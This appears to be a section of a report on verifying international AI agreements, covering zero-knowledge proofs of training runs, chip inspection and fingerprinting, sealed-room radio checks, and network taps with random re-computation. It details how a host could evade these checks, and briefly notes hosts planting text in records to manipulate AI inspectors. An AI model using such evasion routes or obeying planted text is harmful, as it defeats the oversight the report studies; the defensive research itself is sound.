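*C* = *H*(*H*(*S*), *R*(*W*<sub>0</sub>), *R*(*D*))

where *H* is a hash function and *R* is the top of a Merkle tree, as in the warhead passports. The host can later open one training example or a few weights without revealing the rest. The limit itself is public, and the host adds it to the commitment. The description stays private, though the inspector can infer the number of layers and roughly how large the model is.

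An inspection then runs as follows:

1. The inspector picks a random number, the *seed*, and gives the host a commitment to it.
2. She chooses random examples from the dataset. The host runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. Throughout training, the host hashes six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step and publishes the hashes as a chain. A device on the cables separately hashes the messages that pass between the machines.
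4. The inspector signs the end of the chain, so the host can no longer change it, and opens her seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the host has to prove.
5. The host reloads the weights it stored for those steps and repeats the calculation. It then proves that the sampled numbers match the published hashes and follow from one another.

The choice is delayed, as in the Princeton protocol, but here the inspector is also bound, by her commitment to the seed. She therefore cannot choose her questions to suit her interests after seeing the record.

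Each proof of a step also updates a running total of operations:

*F*<sub>*t*</sub> = *F*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *F*<sub>step</sub>, with *F*<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ *F*<sub>max</sub>

The host calculates *F*<sub>step</sub> from the private description inside the proof, so the inspector can check the limit without seeing the model's design.

### How much a sample can miss

Most of the work in a training step is multiplying large tables of numbers. In Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use as their example, multiplying two tables can produce 34 million results, each a sum of 16,384 products. Proving all of them would take far too much computation, so the host proves only 4,605, about one in 7,300.

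Hellman's formula for fake warhead data also applies here. If the host has falsified a fraction *f* of the results and the inspector samples *k* of them, the probability that she misses every false one is (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 4,605 samples, this probability is about 10<sup>−20</sup> if 1 percent of the results are false, and 1 percent if 0.1 percent are false.

The same formula applies to whole steps. If 1 percent of the steps are false and the inspector checks 1,000 at random, her chance of missing them all is about 4 in 100,000. But if only one step in 100,000 is false, she has a 1 percent chance of finding it. One false step could be enough for serious cheating. The host could train a model in secret, swap its weights into the declared run between two steps, and follow the rules before and after. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in general terms and call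 the method "detection-grade". Proving every step would remove the weakness, but they do not think the technique for doing that is ready.

### What it would cost

There are two kinds of cost, one for the proofs and one for training in a way that makes proofs possible.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete training step of the Llama model would take 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and cost about $14,000. They assume a training budget of $100 million and 100,000 steps, or $1,000 a step. Proving a complete step would therefore cost 14 times as much as running it, and proving every step would cost $1.4 billion.

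The proposed mix is much cheaper. The host would prove ten full steps for $140,000 and answer 10,600 smaller challenges for $186,000, a total of $326,000, or 0.33 percent of the budget. Most of the smaller challenges cover a single operation, and the largest cover six of the model's 126 layers.

This price does not cover the 1,000 checked steps needed for the detection rate calculated above. If 1 percent of the steps are false, a check of ten random steps will miss all the false ones 90 percent of the time. The smaller challenges improve the odds of detection, but nobody has worked out by how much. Fully checking 1,000 steps would cost about $14 million, or 14 percent of the budget.

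If an agreement limits only the amount of computing, there are shortcuts. An undeclared step creates extra traffic on the cables, so the inspector can count the steps. Undeclared data shows up when the host has to open the inputs of random steps. If the host trained on *α* times as much data as it declared, *Q* such openings would reveal it with probability

P(detect) = 1 − *α*<sup>−*Q*</sup>

If a model was trained on twice the declared data, seven openings give a 99 percent chance of detecting it. The group estimates that checking a compute limit this way costs $15,000 to $25,000.

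The second kind of overhead arises because the host must be able to repeat a step and get exactly the same numbers, which ordinary training does not allow. Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In the usual 32-bit format, calculating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order they become available. The host would have to use a fixed order, which slows training down.

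The group measured this slowdown using eight GPUs and a Llama model with 7 billion weights. It was 1.6 percent for text sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and 8.2 percent for sequences of 8,192 tokens. Adding an estimated 0.5 to 1.5 percent for the hashing gives a total overhead of roughly 2 to 10 percent.

### What has been run and what has not

The slowdown is the main measurement behind these figures. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculated how much computing the proofs would take by assuming that each GPU performs a million elementary checks per second, which they say may be optimistic. They also assumed about 90 such checks for each multiplication and addition, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. They ran no tests on the 405-billion-weight model.

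No one has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a complete language model in the number format that GPUs use. The group's first target is a model with a million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and they regard this as the riskiest part of the plan. If it fails, they would have to redesign the protocol. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

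The plan also depends on conditions that are hard to meet:

- *Storage.* One copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so the host would keep only the last 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. Keeping all 100,000 would take a thousand times as much. The alternatives are to recreate old steps exactly from occasional backups or to inspect the run in short stretches, each with its own seed.
- *Hardware faults.* GPUs occasionally make errors that nobody notices, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. An honest host could fail a check because of one, and a cheating host could blame one for a false number.
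- *An honest witness on the cables.* The device has to see the traffic between all the machines, and the host must not be able to tamper with it. It does not see what GPUs inside the same machine send each other.

The design does not yet cover models that use only some of their parts for each token, training by trial and error (*reinforcement learning*), or runs spread over several data centres. The first two are increasingly important for the most capable models, so a system used in practice would need to cover them.

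### The best results so far

People have proved real training steps, but on a smaller scale. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. VeriLoRA, from 2026, handles language models with up to 13 billion weights, but it proves only a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that a proof takes 2 to 4 minutes per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. In their test on a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048-token sequences, VeriLoRA took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has.

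Both systems first convert the model's numbers into whole numbers, which are easier to prove things about, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one in ordinary training. Peigné-Lefebvre's group wants to avoid this, which is one reason its proposal is harder to build.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the host prove how well the finished model performs, which avoids the heavy computation needed to prove how it was trained. The host commits to the final weights, the inspector then picks test questions, and the host proves the model's score on them. Because the weights are fixed before the questions are known, the host cannot tune the model to the test. The estimated time is 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but Liang's group got this figure by timing the main operations separately on made-up numbers and adding the times, not by running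 a complete proof. Because the method does not examine training, it cannot enforce a limit on it. A model trained with a hundred times the permitted computing could pass the same test.

| System | What the host proves | Number of weights | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | one training step | 10 million | 15 minutes | run |
| VeriLoRA | one fine-tuning step | 13 billion | about 4 minutes | run |
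| zkLLMPoT | a test result | 13 billion | 131 seconds | sum of parts |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | one pre-training step, by sampling | 405 billion | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | calculated |

Proofs that a finished model produced a given answer have advanced faster than proofs of training. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model, or about 2.5 tokens a second. Xia and colleagues list a newer commercial system that handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-weight model. The two tests differ, but even a rough comparison suggests that proving speeds can rise quickly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and it often involves randomness.

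*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking sampled records on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B" if they mature.

### Undeclared machines and unknown chips

Even a perfect proof would apply only to the run that the host declares. Suppose an agreement limits each run to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The host could train one model with half that amount and prove it correctly, while training another with ten times the limit at a site unknown to the inspector. The proof for the first model would be true, but the inspector would have nothing to challenge about the second, because the host published no commitments for it. Warhead inspections have the same problem when a real warhead has no passport.

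A physical inspection of the declared data centre would not help either. Finding the other building requires intelligence such as satellite images, electricity records and insider reports. Accounting for chips would show whether there is anything to look for. If manufacturers' records show that a country received 100,000 advanced GPUs and inspectors can find only 80,000, the other 20,000 need an explanation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put a training run on the scale of the Llama model at around 10 million GPU-hours, which the missing chips could supply in three weeks.

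A proof also does not show where a calculation took place. Suppose the host declares that the GPUs in building A spent three months training a permitted model, but identical GPUs in building B did that work and sent over the hashes while those in A trained a forbidden model. Every proof about the permitted training is valid because that training really happened. Peigné-Lefebvre's group put a device on the cables because the host would otherwise produce all the evidence itself. To close this gap, the inspector has to physically check on site that the cables she monitors connect the declared machines and that no other connections bypass her device.

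The inspector also needs to know what the chips are. Suppose the host installs GPUs that look like a standard model but work twice as fast. They finish the permitted training in half the declared time and do secret work in the other half, while the inspector, who calculated the site's capacity from the official speed, believes they are fully occupied. The private description of the training step names a type of GPU because different types round differently, but any chip that rounds the same way would give the same results. This gap calls for physically comparing the chips with one the inspector already trusts.

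## Checking AI chips against a reference design

A proof of training would not reveal that a host's GPUs were secretly twice as fast as the standard model, so an inspector has to check the chips themselves. If she attaches monitoring devices to them, she needs to know that the host has not rigged the devices, and the host needs to know that the devices do not copy its AI models.

A monitoring device is easier to check than an AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that all parties use the same simple design and publish it. The design then has no secrets to protect, and each side can scan the devices, take a random sample apart and watch the factory. New START had a more modest rule. According to Vavrek and colleagues, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host 30 days in advance. The host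 could then partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present.

An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and its design is a trade secret that often belongs to a company other than the host. Baker and colleagues also consider the case in which the inspector trusts neither the factory nor the designer. She then has to check both that the chip matches its design and that the design contains no hidden functions. Comparing chips with each other helps only with the first check. If every chip of a type has the same hidden circuit, they will all pass, just as ten empty containers would in a warhead inspection.

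Some proposals put the chip and the monitoring device in one box. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a small extra processor. This processor collects data from the chip and signs general statements, for example that a training run stayed below a limit. All parties would have to be satisfied with the supply chain of the processors and enclosures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds random visits to look for signs of tampering.

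### Microscope images of four chips

Laboratories can already compare a chip with its design, but doing so destroys the chip. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few public tests, which used four chips with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Chips like these consist of *standard cells*, small ready-made blocks that each carry out a simple logical operation.

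A "red team" simulated ten changes per chip, 40 in all among 3.4 million cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the chips already existed, so the team altered the design files instead, making each chip differ from its file in ten places. Some changes added a logic cell where the design had only filler, and others replaced one logic cell with another.

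A "blue team" had to find those places. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip and took several thousand pictures of the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software then lined up the pictures with the design file, cut out every cell and compared it with a model picture of its type. The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The table combines figures from Puschner and colleagues' slides.

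| Feature size | Area | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The three changes the team missed were all replaced cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and the team expects a clean room and a better microscope to help. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the pictures with a method that missed none of the planted changes. But it also found that some possible changes escape this kind of imaging, especially on the 28-nanometre chip.

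AI chips are much larger than those tested, and their features are much smaller. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, measures 814 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image it, and the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. Both figures are optimistic, because they don't include any extra imaging time or errors caused by the finer features.

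Baker and colleagues describe ways to speed this up. A laboratory could grind several copies of the chip down to different layers and scan them at the same time, use microscopes with many beams, or check only one part of the chip, such as a security module. Each of these methods either costs more or checks less.

The blue team also had the complete design file. An inspector using this method would learn the chip's entire design, so the check would not be zero-knowledge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts this disclosure and suggests that international inspectors evaluate the designs, then confirm that a few randomly selected chips follow them.

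A digital proof could keep some of the design secret. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) describes a way for a designer to prove that a secret circuit gives the same output as a public specification for every possible input. The buyer learns roughly how many logic gates the circuit has and how long the proof is, but not how the gates connect. The tests covered arithmetic units and a small component of the AES encryption standard, all far smaller than an AI chip.

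Such a proof applies to the design file, so somebody still has to show that the factory built what the file describes. It would also miss the fast GPU, because that chip's answers are correct even though it produces them in half the time.

### Inspecting a chip without destroying it

X-rays can image the inside of a chip and leave it usable, but in an ordinary laboratory they do not show enough detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) gives the resolution of commercial X-ray scanners as 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, more than ten times the feature size of even the 28-nanometre chip. Experimental machines have reached 100 to 150 nanometres on chips, but only after destructive sample preparation.

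Particle accelerators called synchrotrons produce much better X-ray beams. In 2017 researchers at the Swiss Light Source imaged part of an Intel chip in three dimensions at 15-nanometre resolution, but the region was only 10 micrometres across (described in *SLS-2*, an article about the facility's upgrade). An H100 contains about ten million regions of that size.

Another option is to design the chip for inspection from the start. The hardware designer Andrew Huang did this with the Baochip-1x, which people can examine with infrared light and compare with its published design. Open Source For You reported in 2026 that it was the first production-ready chip made for non-destructive checks. A monitoring device could use such a chip, since its design can be public. AI chips are poorly suited to this approach because their makers want speed and secrecy.

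Any inspection, destructive or not, also checks a chip at only one moment. An inspector who examines a chip in March needs some way to recognise it in June.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

No factory can make two chips exactly alike. Transistors of the same design react slightly differently to the same voltage, and signals take slightly different times to travel along wires of the same design. A *physical unclonable function*, or PUF, is an object or circuit that turns these differences into a fingerprint. The inspector gives it an input, called a challenge, and records the response. The same chip gives nearly the same response every time, while another chip of the same design gives a different one. The factory cannot control these variations, so it cannot make a second chip with the same fingerprint.

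PUFs come in two kinds. Some accept a huge number of challenges, but attackers have trained machine-learning models to predict the responses of many PUFs of this kind. Commercial chips mostly use the kind that accepts only a few challenges, and derive a secret key from the responses.

The fingerprint shows that a chip is the same one as before, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) points out that it does not show whether the factory built the chip as designed. The fingerprint circuit usually takes up a small part of the chip, so a hidden function elsewhere would leave the fingerprint unchanged. A fingerprint that depended on the entire circuitry would be an exception, because any change to the circuitry would give a different key. Bellemare mentions this idea but does not describe a working example.

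A PUF could still replace some seals and tags. After examining a chip by other means, an inspector could record its fingerprint and later check that nobody had swapped the chip. Bellemare suggests a public register of verified chips for this purpose.

Researchers from the warhead field have built a sensor in which the fingerprint does cover the working part. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) describes mixing up to 70 million tiny solid spheres per cubic centimetre into the gel and droplets of a bubble detector. Laser light scatters off the droplets and spheres and produces a complicated pattern. When a neutron turns a droplet into a bubble, the bubble pushes its neighbours aside and changes the pattern.

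The inspector records the patterns for a secret list of laser positions and angles, then hands over the sensor. Later she names some of these settings, and the host shines the laser at each one and sends back the patterns. If they match her records, no neutrons above a certain energy have reached the sensor and nobody has replaced it. She does not have to trust the host's laser or camera, because the host cannot work out the right pattern without the undisturbed sensor. Each sensor has about 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible settings, so a host that measured one every nanosecond would need most of a year to record them all.

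Philippe and d'Errico chose gel to record neutrons because nobody can completely rule out hidden functions in electronics, even with full access to the hardware. Monitoring devices for AI need electronics to analyse traffic between GPUs, so this solution does not carry over directly.

### Radio waves in a sealed room

A fingerprint can also cover a whole room. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) used radio waves to check from a distance that nobody had disturbed the contents of a sealed container. The team included Boaz Barak and Alexander Glaser, who had helped devise the Princeton protocol. The method is mainly meant for monitoring stored warheads, but the paper also lists data centres as a possible use.

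The test room was a steel container 6 metres long, 2.2 metres wide and 2.1 metres high, with empty steel drums inside. One antenna sent radio waves to another at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. The waves bounced off the walls, the drums and 20 small aluminium mirrors before reaching the second antenna. Motors could turn each mirror to 200 positions, and every combination of positions gave a different set of signal strengths.

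An inspection with this system has two phases:

1. The inspector visits once, installs the mirrors and seals the room. She tries a large number of random mirror positions and keeps the list of positions and responses secret.
2. From then on she works remotely. She sends the host a set of positions from her list, and the host has to return the measured response within an agreed short time. She uses each entry once. The next query follows soon, perhaps after about a minute, so that the host has little time to tamper with the room in between.

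She can mix in positions not on her list, so the host never knows which answers she can check. Checking one entry every minute for four weeks would require a list of about 40,000 entries. One measurement takes about 0.4 seconds, so she could collect them all in four and a half hours.

The responses stayed stable enough over four weeks of measurements for the team to tell different mirror positions apart. When the team moved a drum by about a millimetre, the response changed by more than three standard deviations. Moving it 7.5 millimetres changed the response as much as removing the drum.

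A cheating host would have to produce correct responses after changing the room, and it could not measure them all beforehand. The inspector can reliably distinguish at least eight positions per mirror, so there are at least 8<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, possible challenges, and measuring the response to each would take about 15 billion years in total. An exact simulation of the container would be about a thousand times larger than the largest simulations supercomputers can run.

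Machine learning is a greater threat. Tobisch and colleagues trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million responses, which took a week to collect, and could not fool the inspector when the system used 16 to 20 mirrors. By extrapolation, about 3 million responses would break the system with 16 mirrors, and about 11 million would break it with 20. A host could collect those in about two and eight weeks of continuous measurement, respectively. For monitoring over several years, the system would therefore need more mirrors, or the inspector would have to return periodically with a new arrangement.

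The method shows that a room has not changed, but not what was in it at the start. A working data centre also changes all the time, as fans turn and technicians open racks and replace broken parts. Since a movement of a millimetre is enough to cause an alarm, the method seems better suited to a store of spare or switched-off GPUs than to a hall of running ones. It might also work for a small sealed cabinet, if nothing inside moved.

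### A preloaded comparison for a chip package

None of this work compares two chips while hiding their design. No published proposal appears to apply a physical zero-knowledge comparison to chips. Philippe and colleagues mention forensic DNA analysis as another use for their method, but not electronics.

The design below illustrates how such a comparison might work. It is this report's own, and nobody has built or tested it. It applies the preloads of the Princeton protocol to a chip in its package, which contains the silicon, the solder joints underneath and any memory next to it. The beam consists of X-rays because neutrons would pass through something so thin almost unhindered. A plate behind the package accumulates exposure, like the phosphor plates in some medical X-ray machines.

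1. The two sides agree on a total, *N*<sub>max</sub>, for every spot on the plate.
2. The host X-rays genuine packages in private. It then preloads several plates, so that each spot lacks exactly the counts that a genuine package would add.
3. The inspector picks packages from the host's racks and adds a reference item. She assigns the covered plates at random.
4. After the exposure, they uncover the plates. Behind a genuine package, every spot should be close to *N*<sub>max</sub>.

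**A trusted reference.** The inspector can buy a commercial GPU in a shop to use as the reference, which is far easier than taking a warhead off a missile. But she could also take that GPU apart and photograph it, so the preload would protect very little. The preload would be more useful for a chip that a state builds only for itself. The inspector cannot buy such a chip, though, so she needs another reason to trust the reference, as with warheads.

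**Resolution.** Suppose each spot covers a square micrometre of the chip, about what commercial scanners can resolve. Even on the 28-nanometre chip in the microscope test, a spot that size would contain one or two whole cells. Replacing one cell would therefore change one spot very slightly.

Take a larger change, such as a missing piece of wiring that lets 1 percent more X-rays through at one spot. If half the beam normally gets through the package, the count rises by 0.5 × 0.01 × *N*<sub>max</sub>. An H100 has 814 million such spots, and with so many, chance alone will push one or two about six standard deviations away from the average. The change should be at least that large:

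0.005 × *N*<sub>max</sub> ≥ 6√*N*<sub>max</sub>, so *N*<sub>max</sub> ≥ 1.44 million

The Princeton experiment reached 1,191 in each of seven detectors. A change ten times fainter would require 144 million counts per spot.

More X-rays reduce random noise but not the manufacturing variation between packages. Suppose a solder joint stops half the beam, and the same joint is 5 percent thicker in another genuine package. The share of X-rays that get through falls from 50 to 48.3 percent, a relative change of 3.4 percent, which is more than three times the effect of the missing wire. At 1.44 million counts per spot, this change is about 20 standard deviations, so the genuine package fails the check.

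The inspector could allow for larger deviations, but she would miss the wire. Separating the silicon from its package would remove the solder joints, but the wiring also varies from chip to chip. The variation that gives every chip its own fingerprint therefore makes it hard to show that two chips have the same design.

In the ideal case, the mathematics that hides a warhead's design would also hide a chip's, because X-ray counts also follow the Poisson distribution. But with real packages, a thicker joint would show up on the plate at its exact location, and after a few comparisons the inspector would have a map of the joints. An honest host would then fail the test and reveal part of the layout.

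Small errors in the dose would also add up faster than with warheads, because there are many more chips to test. If every exposure were 1 percent too strong, the difference between a spot with the wire and one without it would become visible after about 5,000 tests, and a large data centre has more GPUs than that.

With these numbers, the method could detect only coarse changes, such as an extra chip under the lid. It would need spots perhaps a millimetre across, so small differences between joints would largely average out. An ordinary X-ray image would detect coarse changes just as well, without a preload. It would reveal the positions of the main parts, but these are hardly secret, since anyone who owns the GPU can X-ray it.

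### Chips an inspector can buy or destroy

An inspector cannot buy a warhead or cut one open to see whether it is genuine. Neither limit applies to most chips. GPUs are on sale, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. They put the price of an H100 at about $30,000.

The inspector can start with a simple speed test, running the same calculation on a bought reference GPU and on one of the host's chips and comparing the times. A host could slow its chip down for the test, so Baker and colleagues also suggest a more precise check. The inspector would work out from images how many operations the chip can do per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately, for instance from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

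For the images, the inspector can take chips out of the host's racks and have a laboratory destroy them. Bellemare calls this a "cut-and-choose" protocol, like Bob opening nine of Alice's ten pairs of buckets. She has to choose the chips after the host has installed them, because if she took her sample at the factory, the host could install different ones later.

For a small sample from a large batch, Hellman's formula for fake warhead data gives her chance of missing every altered chip. For larger samples the size of the batch matters too. If *B* of *N* chips are altered and she destroys *n*, she misses all the altered ones with probability

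P(miss) = C(*N* − *B*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

The table shows how many chips she has to destroy for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip. The batch has 10,000 chips and is worth $300 million.

| Altered chips in the batch | Chips to destroy | Value of those chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 100 | 294 | $9 million |
| 10 | about 2,590 | $78 million |
| 1 | 9,500 | $285 million |

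Sampling therefore works well against cheating that needs many altered chips. If a host wants 10 percent more computing power than it declares and uses GPUs that are twice as fast, it has to install about 1,000 of them in this batch, and a sample of 29 will probably include at least one. A batch of 100,000 chips with the same share altered would still need a sample of about 29.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it receives. If it recognised only half of them, the inspector would need to send roughly twice as many chips. Imaging one chip completely would take three and a half years on one microscope, so imaging 29 would take about a century of microscope time. Much coarser images should be enough to show that a chip has twice as many processing units, but they might not show a small hidden circuit.

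Cutting open a chip also reveals its design to whoever looks at the images. That matters little for a GPU that is on sale or a monitoring device with a published design. For a secret chip, the two sides would need an information barrier, a machine that keeps the images inside and reports only whether they match the reference design. This would bring the same difficulties that warhead inspectors have had with their information barriers. Baker and colleagues warn that technology for confidential disclosure is secure only on hardware that the inspector already has other reasons to trust.

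Sampling is least useful where a single altered device can do serious damage. Suppose a site has 1,000 monitoring devices and the inspector has rigged one to copy the host's model. If the host takes 100 at random and destroys them to inspect them, it has a 10 percent chance of finding the rigged one. It can improve its chances by inspecting the rest without damaging them, which is easier if the devices are simple. It can also limit how much data any device can send out.

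*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid the problem. In its design, both sides have to trust only some analog parts that they can inspect, and no digital components.

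## Checking AI workloads with network taps and random re-computation

An inspector can also check a piece of AI work by running it again and comparing the results. This re-computation takes far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires the model and the data, which the host wants to keep secret. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which machines would repeat the work without letting the inspector see it. The overview is a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya published it so that specialists could point out its mistakes.

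The draft assumes a worst case in which the host government colludes with its companies to do forbidden AI work in secret, and the inspector's government wants to steal the host's models. The equipment has to use parts already on sale and be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

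An agreement might allow only approved models, or forbid uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. The total amount of computing reveals little about whether a host obeys such rules, so Cankaya wants records detailed enough to identify each run of a model.

### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot, and the data centre sends back an answer. The system would handle it as follows:

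1. The inspector's *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, cover every link between a group of servers and the outside. They pick up the question and the answer along with everything else that passes.
2. Each tap hashes the traffic in portions, without working out what it contains, and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The hashes commit the host to everything that went in or came out.
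3. The host keeps the traffic in plain text. It also writes a *manifest*, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. Some time later, the inspector picks hashes at random. Her choice travels over a one-way link into an isolated facility inside the host's data centre.
5. The host enters the plain text for those hashes, along with its manifest entries and the technical details of the original run.
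6. At least three small clusters of computers receive the same data. The host trusts one, the inspector another and a third party the last, and the three have different suppliers and different software. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the model on the question again and compares the answer with the recorded one. It then checks whether the work was allowed.
7. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, both sides receive the same short message, which might contain nothing but the hashes that passed.

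If the host cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the inspection. If the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the host may have lied or something may have broken, so the parties investigate. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the facility. A rigged cluster could disagree on purpose to leak one bit of secret information to the inspector, so the parties must agree on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

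Checking whether a model is on an approved list is simple, but recognising a forbidden use takes judgement. The draft suggests using AI inspectors that read the records inside the facility and return a verdict. It lists stopping a host from planting text in the records to manipulate these AI inspectors as an unsolved problem. Because the human inspector keeps the hashes, she can have old records re-examined when better software is available, so a cheating host would have to fool that software too.

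### Trusting glass instead of chips

Thirty years of work on information barriers have not produced a complex electronic device that rival states both trust. Cankaya concludes that AI verification should stop looking for one. In the proposed system, each side relies only on its own computers. Both sides have to trust the analog parts that connect the computers, because these determine where information can go:

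- *Fibre splitters* copy a signal. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibres so that light from one continues into both.
- *Optical isolators* let light through in one direction only.
- *Enclosures* prevent signals from bypassing the monitored cables.

None of these contains logic where someone could hide a function. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope, or remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

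If the inspector supplies the tap, the host may worry that it sends out more than hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre therefore gives the host a copy of the signal, which the host compares with hashes computed from its own record of the traffic. Any extra bit would show up as a difference. The tap could still hide information in the exact timing or colour of its light pulses, so the host's own equipment receives the signal and sends it out again at fixed times. The host could change the hashes at this step, so a second splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the tap, which compares it with what it sent.

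The host might also try to smuggle secrets out through ordinary traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway designed to prevent this. The gateway writes random numbers over the packet header fields that can take almost any value, since a host could use them to carry hidden messages. Neither side may choose these numbers alone, because it could then send messages through them. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit, writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random.

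Inside the isolated facility, each side also has to use fast AI chips that it may not be able to vouch for. The draft puts a small, simple computer in charge of them. This computer gives the chips the inputs but not the answer the host recorded, then compares their output with that answer itself. A rigged chip therefore has to do the calculation, because it cannot just repeat the recorded answer.

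The inspector picks which records to check only after the hashes have fixed them. This order comes directly from the warhead protocols, where the preloads in the covered detectors are fixed before she assigns the detectors to warheads. If the host knew her choice in advance, it could keep honest records of only those runs.

In the Princeton protocol, no instrument ever holds the warhead's design, because the preload cancels the image as the detector records it. The isolated facility lacks this protection, since all three clusters hold the host's weights and its customers' data in readable form, and one cluster belongs to the inspector. Only walls, one-way links and the comparison of outputs keep the secrets from leaking. The facility is therefore an information barrier, and Cankaya cites two such barriers for warheads as precedents.

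The facility therefore needs tighter isolation than the rest of the data centre. Even a leak of a few bits from the inspector's cluster could matter. But the facility might fill only three server racks, which are easier to guard than a hall full of GPUs.

### How many records to check

Hellman's formula for fake warhead data applies here too. If 1 percent of the records are false and the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of missing them all is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9 percent, so she finds at least one with a probability of about 95 percent. The appendix to Cankaya's draft gives these values:

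| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

As with chips, the sample does not have to grow with the total, which makes the method attractive for very large data centres.

The same property means that a small percentage of false requests can hide a lot of work. The draft's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If one request in a million were false, there would be 17,000 false requests a day, and a day's 3,000 checks would have only a 0.3 percent chance of finding one. If both sides continued at these rates for a year, the inspector would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one.

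Re-computing a sample takes little processing power. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) estimates that three server processors could perform the raw operations needed to check 3,200 requests a day, each with about 6,000 tokens of question and answer, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Imitating a GPU's rounding exactly would take at least ten times as much processing power, which is still very little compared with the fleet's.

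The estimate takes the 3,200 requests from 50 batches of 64, because GPUs process many customers' requests together. This sample would be poor if the host falsified whole batches. If 0.1 percent of batches were false, 50 random batches would include a false one only 5 percent of the time, while 3,200 independent draws would include one 96 percent of the time. The inspector should therefore take each request from a different batch.

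The formula also assumes that re-computation exposes every false record it touches. Whether it does depends on how closely two honest computers agree.

### Why honest machines disagree

As in training, rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and how it splits them varies with the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests in the batch. A customer's answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

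*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that these differences are tiny for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical numbers. Changing the batch size shifted them by up to about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in the less precise 16-bit arithmetic.

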